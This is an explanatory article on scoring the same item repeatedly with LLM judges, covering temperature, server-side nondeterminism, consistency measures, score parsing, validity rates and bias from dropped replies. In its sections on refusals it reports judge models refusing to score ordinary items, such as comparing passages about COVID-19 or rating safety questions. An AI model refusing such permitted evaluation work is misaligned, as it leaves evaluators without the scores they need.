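# Repeated sampling of numeric scores from language models: mean, spread and validity rate

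## What it means to score the same item several times

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare pieces of text. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, test products before release and provide feedback for training new models, and some education software uses them to grade essays. Judges are much cheaper and faster than human graders, but the same judge, given the same text and instructions twice, may return two different scores, and occasionally its reply contains no usable score. A common remedy is to ask several times and report the mean of the scores, their spread, and the share of replies that contained a usable score.

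*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularized the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge". In its pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In its single-answer grading, which later papers usually call pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Zheng and colleagues suspected that absolute scores would shift more than comparisons if the judge model changed.

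Repeated sampling of numeric scores uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge, a language model, scores a single item on its own. For example, the item might be a chatbot's answer to the question of why ice floats. The prompt gives the judge the question and the answer, lists the criteria (correct physics, clarity for a beginner) and asks for a whole number from 1 to 10 at the end.

### From tokens to a score

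Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Bryn Mawr College's lecture slides *20 LLMs* (2025) describe the same process. When a model acting as a judge gives a score of 7, it has therefore sampled both the score and any text it wrote before it.

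Temperature controls how random each draw is. The lecture in University of Washington's *Large Language Models* describes it as a control on the entropy, or roughly the unpredictability, of the next-token probabilities. Suppose that, at the point where the score is due, the judge assigns a probability of 60% to "7", 30% to "8" and 10% to "6". At temperature 1, scores are drawn with those probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle "7" comes out every time.

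A sample is one complete reply from the judge to the same prompt about the same item, and it gives at most one score. Each sample comes from a separate call in which the judge does not see its earlier replies, so the samples are independent.

A judge's score distribution gives the probability that it will assign each possible score to an item under fixed settings. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) treats a single score as one noisy draw from that distribution. The mean of several draws is then a Monte Carlo estimate of the score the judge would give on average.

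A single score from a language model can easily differ from the score that model gives most often. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, drew ten scores per response at temperature 0.7 from each of twelve judge models. Individual scores matched the judge's own most frequent score only 70–80% of the time for the most consistent judges, and 40–50% of the time for the least consistent.

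### Voting on answers

Combining several replies from one model became popular for problems with a single right answer, which are a different kind of task from scoring. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that prompts a model to reason step by step before answering. It samples many replies at a temperature above 0, so that the reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) differ. It then ignores the traces and takes the most frequent final answer.

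"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" (2022) describes a method that samples several replies to the same problem and takes the most common answer. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The model's most probable reply was 40 miles, which is wrong, but two sampled replies reasoned differently and both arrived at the correct answer of 25. The method assumes that correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer while mistakes scatter. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

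According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote can recover the right answer even if the model reaches it in only 30% of its traces, as long as the wrong answers are spread thinly over many values. If the wrong answers are concentrated on one value, the vote selects that value instead. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested this on two sizes of the open model Qwen3, changing only whether reasoning mode was on. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on the MATH-500 problems. Agreement among samples is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer when reasoning is on.

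Stronger models also leave less for a vote to repair. In a small study of Gemini 2.5 models, Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found a gain of 1.6 percentage points on MATH-500 from 15 samples, starting from 98%. (Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer, where Wang and colleagues simply counted.)

### What changes when the output is a rating

Voting counts only whether answers match, so it treats 25 miles as no closer to 26 than to 900. Ratings have an order, so the size of a disagreement matters. A judge that gives an answer 7 and then 8 is much more consistent than one that gives it 7 and then 2.

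If a judge gives one item scores of 5, 5, 7, 8 and 9, the vote returns 5, although three of the five scores are higher. The mean, 6.8, uses every score. Averaging doesn't suit the cyclist's distances of 40, 25 and 25 miles, because their mean of 30 is wrong and no trace reached it. But a rating of 6.8 makes sense even though the judge can only write whole numbers, because it means slightly below 7. Averaging assumes that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

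There may also be no correct score. Two careful teachers can give the same essay a 6 and an 8 without either having made a mistake. Repeated ratings estimate the judge's average score for the item under the chosen prompt and settings, whereas a vote on an arithmetic answer aims at a fact that doesn't depend on the model. Whether to summarize the ratings by their mean, median or most frequent score is a separate choice. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found the mean more accurate than the most frequent score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

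The measure of uncertainty also changes. The 2022 method uses the share of samples that agree with the winning answer as a rough gauge of confidence. With ratings, that share is two out of three for both 7, 7, 8 and 7, 7, 1, but the standard deviation differs, at 0.58 for the first set and 3.46 for the second.

### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Papers on judges often use "self-consistency" to mean a judge's measured agreement with itself, not the voting method of the same name. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) uses the word this way. Two small open models each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same number all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters.

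Other judges are far less consistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions. The gap between the two studies means that a figure for one judge on one task is a poor guide to other judges or tasks. It can't be used to rank the judges, because the studies used different models, texts and scales.

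*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses a less ambiguous name, "intra-judge consistency", and defines it as the stability of a judge's output over repeated trials with the question, answers, prompt and settings fixed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes a closely related measure as "consistency, not correctness", and Tiwari's correlations show why this distinction is needed.

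### Judging again or generating again

In a chatbot evaluation, the chatbot samples its answer token by token and the judge samples its score the same way, so chance affects both. Scoring one saved answer ten times repeats only the judging. Asking the chatbot the question again produces a new answer, which is a new item and may deserve a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation from resampling the answering model "prediction variance".

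Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give the two sources separate places in an equation for a single score:

score = overall mean + question effect + generation effect + judge offset + residual

The generation effect is the part of the score that changes when the model writes a new answer to the same question. The judge offset is how far a judge tends to score above or below the panel average. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the residual combines the noise from calling the same judge again with other effects, such as a particular judge's dislike of a particular kind of answer, and the data cannot separate them. On MT-Bench, which uses a 1–10 scale, the estimated variance from generation ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

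Grading the same answer more than once isolates the variation that comes from the grading itself. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026). They collected three sets of responses from each of three AI systems and graded every set three times. With the responses held fixed, a system's accuracy varied between gradings with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points. Between sets of responses, the standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 points. These figures come from pass-or-fail verdicts on thousands of small claims, so they are a poor guide to the amount of noise in a single 1–10 rating, but the same design can be used to measure it.

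Repeated gradings of the same response set are not independent measurements of the system, because they share whatever was good or bad about that set. Shaik and colleagues graded three response sets three times each, so they based their confidence intervals on three observations rather than nine. Similarly, ten scores for one answer about ice are ten measurements of how this judge rates that answer, but only one sample of the chatbot's ability to explain physics.

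### Ten calls, worked through

Evaluators do make around ten calls in practice. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on each of 200 instances per task, and Lail and Markham used eight calls per response. Suppose, then, that ten calls about the ice answer return these scores:

7, 8, 7, 6, 8, 7, 4, 7, 8

The tenth reply praises the explanation at length but gives no number. A valid score is a number on the allowed scale that a stated rule can extract from the reply, so this set has nine valid scores out of ten requested samples.

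| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
| Mean | 62 ÷ 9 | 6.89 |
| Median | fifth of the nine scores in order | 7 |
| Mode | most frequent score (four times) | 7 |
| Spread | √(12.89 ÷ 8) | 1.27 |
| Standard error | 1.27 ÷ √9 | 0.42 |

The validity rate divides by all the samples requested, while the other quantities use only the nine valid scores. Counting the empty reply as a zero would lower the mean to 6.2 by treating a formatting failure as a low score for the physics.

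The spread is the standard deviation of the valid scores. The squared differences between each score and the mean add up to 12.89. The standard deviation is the square root of that sum divided by 8, one less than the number of scores. We divide by 8 instead of 9 because the differences are measured from the mean of these same nine scores, which is always a little closer to them than the judge's long-run average is. Dividing by 9 would give 1.20 and tend to understate the judge's variability.

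Published studies use different divisors for the standard deviation, so they should report which one they used. Shaik and colleagues divide by n − 1, while Tiwari divides by n. With only three scores per answer, dividing by n makes every standard deviation about 18% smaller.

The standard error is the spread divided by the square root of the number of valid scores. It is roughly how far a mean of nine scores tends to fall from the average of endlessly many calls. The standard error shrinks with more calls, whereas the spread settles towards a fixed value. With 36 valid scores and the same spread of 1.27, the standard error would be 0.21.

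The mean of 6.89 estimates the average score this judge gives this answer with this prompt and these settings. The spread of 1.27 measures how far the score from a single call typically falls from that average, but not how far the average is from the score a careful physicist would give. The validity rate of 90% is the share of calls that produced a score.

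## Why the same judge gives different scores

An LLM judge's score can change between identical calls for two reasons. The software picks each token at random, and the arithmetic behind the token probabilities can give slightly different results from call to call. Lowering the temperature reduces only the first source of variation, so scores still vary at temperature 0.

### From probabilities to a score

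A language model first computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw number that is higher for likelier tokens. The software divides the logits by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. The logits affect the probabilities only through their differences. In the earlier example, the judge gave "7" a probability of 60%, "8" 30% and "6" 10% at temperature 1, so the logit of "7" was 0.69 higher than that of "8". Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 doubles this difference.

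| Temperature | "6" | "7" | "8" | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 47% | 33% | 7.14 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 78% | 20% | 7.17 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.00 | 0 |

At temperature 0, the software skips the formula and always picks the most likely token, so every score is 7. This removes the spread, but the scores no longer reflect the probability the judge assigns to 8, and the mean drops to 7.00.

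The table covers only the last token. Many judges write an explanation first, and each token of it changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. Suppose the judge opens with praise for the physics in 70% of its replies about the ice answer. In the other 30%, it opens with a complaint that the answer leaves out hydrogen bonds. After praise, it gives a 7 with probability 40% and an 8 with probability 60%. After the complaint, it gives a 5 with probability 60% and a 6 with probability 40%. Overall, the mean is 6.94 and the spread is 1.12. About 81% of the variance (the square of the spread) comes from differences in the opening, and the other 19% comes from sampling the digit.

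At temperature 0, this judge would always open with praise and give an 8, one point above its average. The final score can also look more certain than it is. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning before scoring can concentrate the score token's probability on fewer values, even though another trace might have led to a different score.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Hosted services, which run a model on the provider's computers for many customers at once, often return different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The best-known explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

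The differences in score start with rounding. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each logit. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, with three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

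A customer's result depends on how busy the server is. To save time, servers process requests from different customers together in a batch. No text leaks between requests, but the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and rounding can then change the result. Adding in the same order gives the same answer. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common theory that results vary because a GPU's parallel units finish in a different order each time.

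To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

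Such a switch needs a near-tie between two tokens. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The most probable next token differed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and in every case the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other. If those two tokens were the only candidates, their probabilities would be at most about 51% and 49%.

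A lead of 0.69 for "7" over "8" is far too wide for this to reverse. But a judge that writes an explanation generates many more tokens, and any of them could be a near-tie. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of flipping, more than 40% of 300-token explanations would contain at least one flip, and the rest of the text could then differ.

Storing numbers with more digits makes the results more consistent. In another run of the same test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit number format), 45 with the more precise float16 and none with 32-bit numbers. Using 32-bit numbers roughly doubles the memory and computation required. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found that 32-bit numbers reduce variation, and reported that the type and number of GPUs affect how much the results vary.

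Changes in the serving software can also change replies. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched three open models between two implementations of attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. At temperature 0, the switch changed the text of 39–55% of answers to math problems. When Qwen3-8B, one of the three, answered the same problems again on unchanged software, under 1% of its answers differed.

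Prefix caching, in which a server stores and reuses its computation for the start of a prompt, changed 30–52% of answers in Verma's tests. This matters for repeated scoring because every call after the first sends a prompt the server may have already processed. However, different wording doesn't always change the result. In one test, switching attention software changed 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers, while the model's accuracy was 90.2% with one version and 92.6% with the other.

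Providers can change the system behind a model without changing the model's version name, as Ayyagari points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). Ten scores collected over a month may therefore come from slightly different systems.

People who run a judge on their own machines can get identical replies to repeated requests by using deterministic software, but it is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which keeps the fast routines, checks their output and regenerates the tokens that fail the check. Its overhead depends on how many requests need exact repeatability.

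### What makes samples independent

Samples are independent if, once the judge's score distribution is known, one score doesn't help predict the next. This requires separate calls with fresh random draws in each. The standard error calculation assumes independence.

Repeated samples are not independent when a service stores a complete reply and returns it each time the same request arrives. Suppose five of ten calls return copies of one reply. Its score then counts five times, and the mean of all ten is only as precise as the mean of about 3.3 independent samples. Discarding the four extra copies would leave six independent samples. Ayyagari recommends turning caching off where the provider allows it. Otherwise the evaluator can add a different meaningless string to each prompt, though this may shift the score slightly. Prefix caching is much less of a problem, because the model still generates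 a new reply.

A seed sets the starting point of the random number generator, so ten calls with the same seed may return ten copies of one sample, even at a high temperature. Girrbach and colleagues used different seeds for their ten scores per response. But a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical replies, because it doesn't control numerical differences between servers, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

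Asking for ten scores in one reply saves money, but the judge writes the second score with the first already in its context and may just repeat it. The same problem arises when one reply covers several criteria. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, used a prompt that asks for relevance, accuracy and completeness in that order, with reasoning before each score. Ten replies give ten independent scores for completeness, but the three scores within a reply can rise and fall together because the judge scores completeness with any harsh comments about relevance already in its context. *Rating Roulette* avoided this by sending a separate prompt for each criterion.

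At temperature 0, separate calls may not be independent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced the same number of flips, which suggests that the server switches between a few fixed ways of doing the arithmetic. Ten calls sent in the same minute of low traffic might all be computed the same way and return the same score, while calls spread over a day might not.

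### How much scores vary in practice

*Rating Roulette* ran three open judges three times each at temperature 0.6. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good. The correction for chance matters when one label dominates. If a judge calls 95% of summaries accurate, two runs that assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree 90.5% of the time.

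| Judge | SummaC: is the summary factually consistent? | MT-Bench: which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On the third benchmark, SummEval, the judges scored news summaries from 1 to 5. The DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent on fluency. On SummaC, *Rating Roulette* found that prompting with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning barely affected consistency, changing alpha by less than 0.02.

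Lau had five commercial models score answers from a company chatbot on a scale from 0 to 1, ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1. Completeness scores varied the most. Lowering the temperature made scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more consistent and removed nearly all of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores, which at temperature 1 had included both 0 and 1 for the accuracy of the same answer in different runs. It barely reduced the variation in the two Claude models' scores, and Claude Haiku 4.5's average spread for completeness was higher at temperature 0 than at 1.

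Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, tested four judges on Google's cloud service with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. Each judge evaluated the same saved answers from ten models ten times. The flip rate is the chance that two of these runs disagreed. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and two runs disagreed if they gave different verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and two runs disagreed if they differed on which of two models scored higher, or on whether the models tied.

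| Judge | Arena-Hard flips | AlpacaEval 2 flips | MT-Bench flips | Mean MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

(The MT-Bench flip rates cover only the opening question of each conversation.)

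The averages combine different results for easy and hard comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari found that this disagreement rate was similar for every judge, at 34–40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons got different verdicts across runs.

The study by Girrbach and colleagues is closest to ordinary repeated scoring. Its judges scored responses to 5,000 prompts on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. Training a model to judge doesn't guarantee stable scores. Selene 70B, which was trained specifically for judging, was among the most consistent, but so was the general-purpose Qwen2.5 70B. The 7B version of Prometheus, another specialist, was among the least consistent. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, where a one-point change can easily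 reorder two responses.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the differences come from the choice of measure. The judge that gives 7, 8 and 6 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would look quite different in each study:

| Measure | Study | Result for this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores equal to the most frequent score | Girrbach and colleagues | 60% |
| Chance that two runs disagree | Ayyagari | 54% |
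| Chance that three runs all agree | *Rating Roulette* | 24% |
| Spread | Lau | 0.60 |

Alpha can't go in the table because it depends on the whole set of items. If a judge gives almost every summary a 5 for fluency, chance agreement is very high, and alpha can be low even when most scores repeat. This may partly explain the poor fluency results.

The spread also depends on the scale. A spread of 0.1 on Lau's scale from 0 to 1 is as large, relative to the range, as a spread of 0.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. Finer scales leave more room for small changes, but Tiwari's two judges still repeated their exact score on more than 92% of answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

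Judges are less consistent on close cases than on clear ones. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini chose Llama 4 Maverick's answers over the reference model's 39.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B's 39.3% of the time, and it reversed the order of the two models in four of ten runs. Scores also vary more when items are unclear. On MT-Bench, Ayyagari had the judges score follow-up answers without showing them the earlier conversation. Gemini's scores had an average spread of 0.21 on these answers and 0.11 on answers to opening questions.

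Lau's completeness criterion may have been unclear in the same way. In one answer, a chatbot explained why it couldn't supply a diagram. Gemini scored the answer 1 for completeness because it justified the limitation, whereas a GPT model scored it 0.5 because it suggested no alternatives. If the prompt doesn't specify how to score such an answer, a single judge could give either score in different runs.

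The choice of judge strongly affects how much scores vary, but a judge's stability in one setting is weak evidence of its stability in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's study, but in Lau's study its completeness scores varied widely on some questions, even at temperature 0. The tasks were different, and the model may have been served differently. Ayyagari also didn't disable caching, so stored replies could explain some of Haiku's consistency, and all the flip rates in that study may be too low.

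### Which temperature to use

If a judge is already in use, it should be sampled at its current settings. Suppose a school's grading software calls a judge once per essay at temperature 0.7. Repeated calls at 0.7 show how much a student's grade depends on chance, while calls at 0 would hide most of that variation. If the software runs at temperature 0, repeated calls at 0 measure the variation that remains.

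An evaluator who is free to choose will usually learn more from several samples at a temperature above 0, because their mean reflects all the explanations the judge might write, not just one. *Rating Roulette* compared the options on SummaC, using human labels as the standard:

| Judge | Average single run | No sampling | Majority vote of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
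| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The paper concludes that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. The gains from voting are clearer, at 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. The labels are yes-or-no, so these results may not fully apply to averaged ratings.

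Temperature may have little effect on a judge's average score over many items. Lau found broadly similar means at temperatures 0 and 1. But similar averages can hide large shifts on single items, such as the jump from 6.94 to 8 for the ice answer.

Numerical differences between servers still shift token probabilities slightly at higher temperatures, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that this could affect results at those temperatures too. The effect on a single digit is small. In the ice example, adding 0.05 to the logit of "7" would raise its probability from 60% to about 61%.

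At temperature 0, repeated calls still help check whether a score is reproducible. But their standard error is unreliable, because the calls may share the same server conditions. A few calls at different times of day are a better check than many sent at once.

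## Reading scores from replies and reporting the validity rate

Each call to an LLM judge returns text, and a parser, which is a short program, has to find the score in it. The parser's fixed rules determine which replies count as containing a usable score, so the mean, the spread and the validity rate all depend on them.

### How a parser finds the score

Suppose the prompt about the ice answer asks the judge to finish with "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 10. A strict parser first checks the provider's software for why the reply ended: the model finished, hit the length limit or refused. It then finds the last "Score:", reads the number after it, and checks that it is a whole number in range. If any check fails, the parser records the type of failure and keeps the text.

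The check for a cut-off reply comes first because a reply that hits the length limit partway through "10" ends in "Score: 1", which looks valid. The parser looks for the last "Score:" because a judge may mention a provisional score before settling on another. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study that asked language models for probabilities from 0 to 100, takes the last "Probability:" field in each reply. In its trial runs, some replies gave an estimate in the body and again at the end.

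| End of the reply | Strict parser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score: 7 | 7 | whole number on the scale |
| Score: 8/10 | 8 | the 10 matches the top of the scale |
| Score: 7-8 | failure | two numbers |
| Score: 7.5 | failure | not a whole number |
| Score: 11 | failure | off the scale |
| Score: high | failure | no number |
| Physics 8, clarity 6 | failure | no "Score:" and two candidates |
| The explanation is clear and | failure | length limit |

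Replies such as "8/10" need a separate rule, since a parser that takes the last number in the reply would read the score as 10. Another common mistake is a search pattern that tries the digits 1 to 9 before 10, which reads "10" as 1 unless it also checks where the number ends. Both mistakes produce legal scores and so don't show up in the validity rate, but they can be found by checking a sample of replies by hand.

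In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, and rejected ranges such as "7–8" and phrases such as "around 7". A more lenient parser could read "7–8" as the midpoint, 7.5, or the first number, 7. Always taking the first number would lower the mean a little. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did use the start of a range, but to match feedback on students' programs to line numbers.

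Changing only the parser can change a study's main result. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had twelve models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, to test whether earlier verdicts in the same conversation affect the next one. The first parser had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first, so it classified many hedged replies as "no". A symmetric parser changed 1,643 of the 75,898 replies from "no" to "yes". This increased the estimated effect from −0.14 to −0.17 standard deviations on the same replies.

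### Refusals and empty replies

Refusals and malformed replies both leave gaps in the data, but they have different causes and remedies. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges and recorded each call as a verdict, a refusal or a malformed reply. On a task that involved picking the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies in 1,000 calls.

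Counting the refusals as formatting errors would give a format failure rate of 41.7%. Among the 751 calls that Sonnet attempted, the rate was 22.4%. A clearer prompt might fix the malformed replies, but probably not the refusals. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

Providers label refusals differently. When a reply is refused, Anthropic's service lists the stop reason as "refusal", services compatible with OpenAI's list it as a content filter, and Google's lists it as safety or recitation. A parser that recognizes only one of these labels will report a refusal rate of zero for every other provider.

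Refusals can also depend on the question, regardless of the answer's quality. In tests of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) found that its judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of six safety questions for every model it assessed. The reported safety average therefore came from only four questions. Readers can see such a gap only if the report gives a count of valid scores for each question.

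Many prompts ask for the score in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read directly, but a reply can be well-formed JSON and still have empty fields. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had eight judges assess code comments in five languages and return JSON. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 60% of Qwen3-VL-235B's replies on Polish comments, and more than 80% on Dutch ones, had the right structure with nothing in the fields. A parser that checks only whether the JSON is well formed would accept all of these replies, so it also has to check that the score field holds a number on the scale.

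### How often replies fail

Failures are often rare when the prompt asks for nothing but a number on a short scale. In another of the *JudgeSense* tasks, the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. None of the 25 judges refused, and no judge's malformed rate was above 0.8%. Xu and colleagues also asked for a bare number, and their judges failed on 0.9% to 2.6% of replies:

| Judge | Failure rate | Words instead of a number | Off the scale | Range or approximate value | Length limit |
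|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 31% | 24% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1% | 28% | 21% | 11% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8% | 22% | 19% | 12% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 30% | 22% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4% | 27% | 25% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 35% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 42% | 26% | 21% | 11% |

The last four columns break down each judge's failures. Replies were limited to 16 tokens, so a judge that began with an explanation could be cut off before giving a score. The figures for Qwen3-14B are slightly inconsistent. 47% of a 1.8% failure rate is about 0.85% of replies, but Xu and colleagues report that only 0.4% of its replies hit the limit.

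Structured replies can be just as reliable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, made 486,620 calls to one judge that had to return three JSON fields. At least 99.99% of the replies were valid JSON.

Other combinations of judge and task fail much more often. Katzy and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts. The failures in their study came from broken JSON, refusals, and text that repeated itself until it hit the length limit. In Temkit's study, 5,965 of 84,088 replies (7.09%) had no readable verdict. Most of those came from Qwen3 30B, which failed 28.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 22.3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed only 0.05% of the time. The two models with high failure rates often wrote conditional replies beginning with phrases like "This depends on".

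A failure rate therefore describes a judge, a prompt and a parser together. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) used fixed text patterns to extract models' answers to test questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the patterns failed on 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model and on none from the next size up. The prompt's wording also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5's malformed rate on the COVID-19 passages was 32.7% with one set of prompts and 12.2% with the reworded set. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that some of their wordings didn't explicitly limit the judge to a one-letter answer.

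Failures can also cluster on particular criteria and particular answers. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored 1,200 answers from an AI coach for dental hygiene students on seven criteria, so each judge should have produced 8,400 scores. Gemma-4-31B failed to produce 137 (1.6%), of which 107 were for correctness or completeness. Its failures were more common with longer prompts, and the prompts for these two criteria included a reference answer. Qwen3.8-27B failed to produce 54 scores, 25 of them for following instructions. The two commercial judges had no missing scores, but they ran through a chat interface, so the comparison may not be fair.

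Gemma's 137 missing scores were 1.6% of its total, but they affected 125 different answers. An analysis that required all seven scores from Gemma would lose 10.4% of the answers.

The missing scores may also have belonged to worse answers. In 35 cases the coach's reply had hit its own length limit, and nearly all of these replies ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Gemma gave no correctness score for three of the 35 (8.6%) and no completeness score for five (14.3%), compared with 4.8% and 4.2% across all 1,200 answers. The counts are small, but if failures are more common on bad answers, ignoring them will inflate the average.

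### What dropping failures does to the mean

The simplest treatment is to drop the failed replies and average the rest. Let p be the probability that a reply is valid, V the mean of the valid scores, and F the mean score that the failed replies would have had. The mean over all replies is then

pV + (1 − p)F

Dropping the failures gives V instead. The bias is the difference between the two:

V − [pV + (1 − p)F] = (1 − p)(V − F)

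The bias is zero if every reply is valid, or if the failed replies would have had the same average score as the valid ones. It is positive if the failed replies would have scored lower on average. More calls don't reduce the bias, because the number of calls doesn't appear in the formula.

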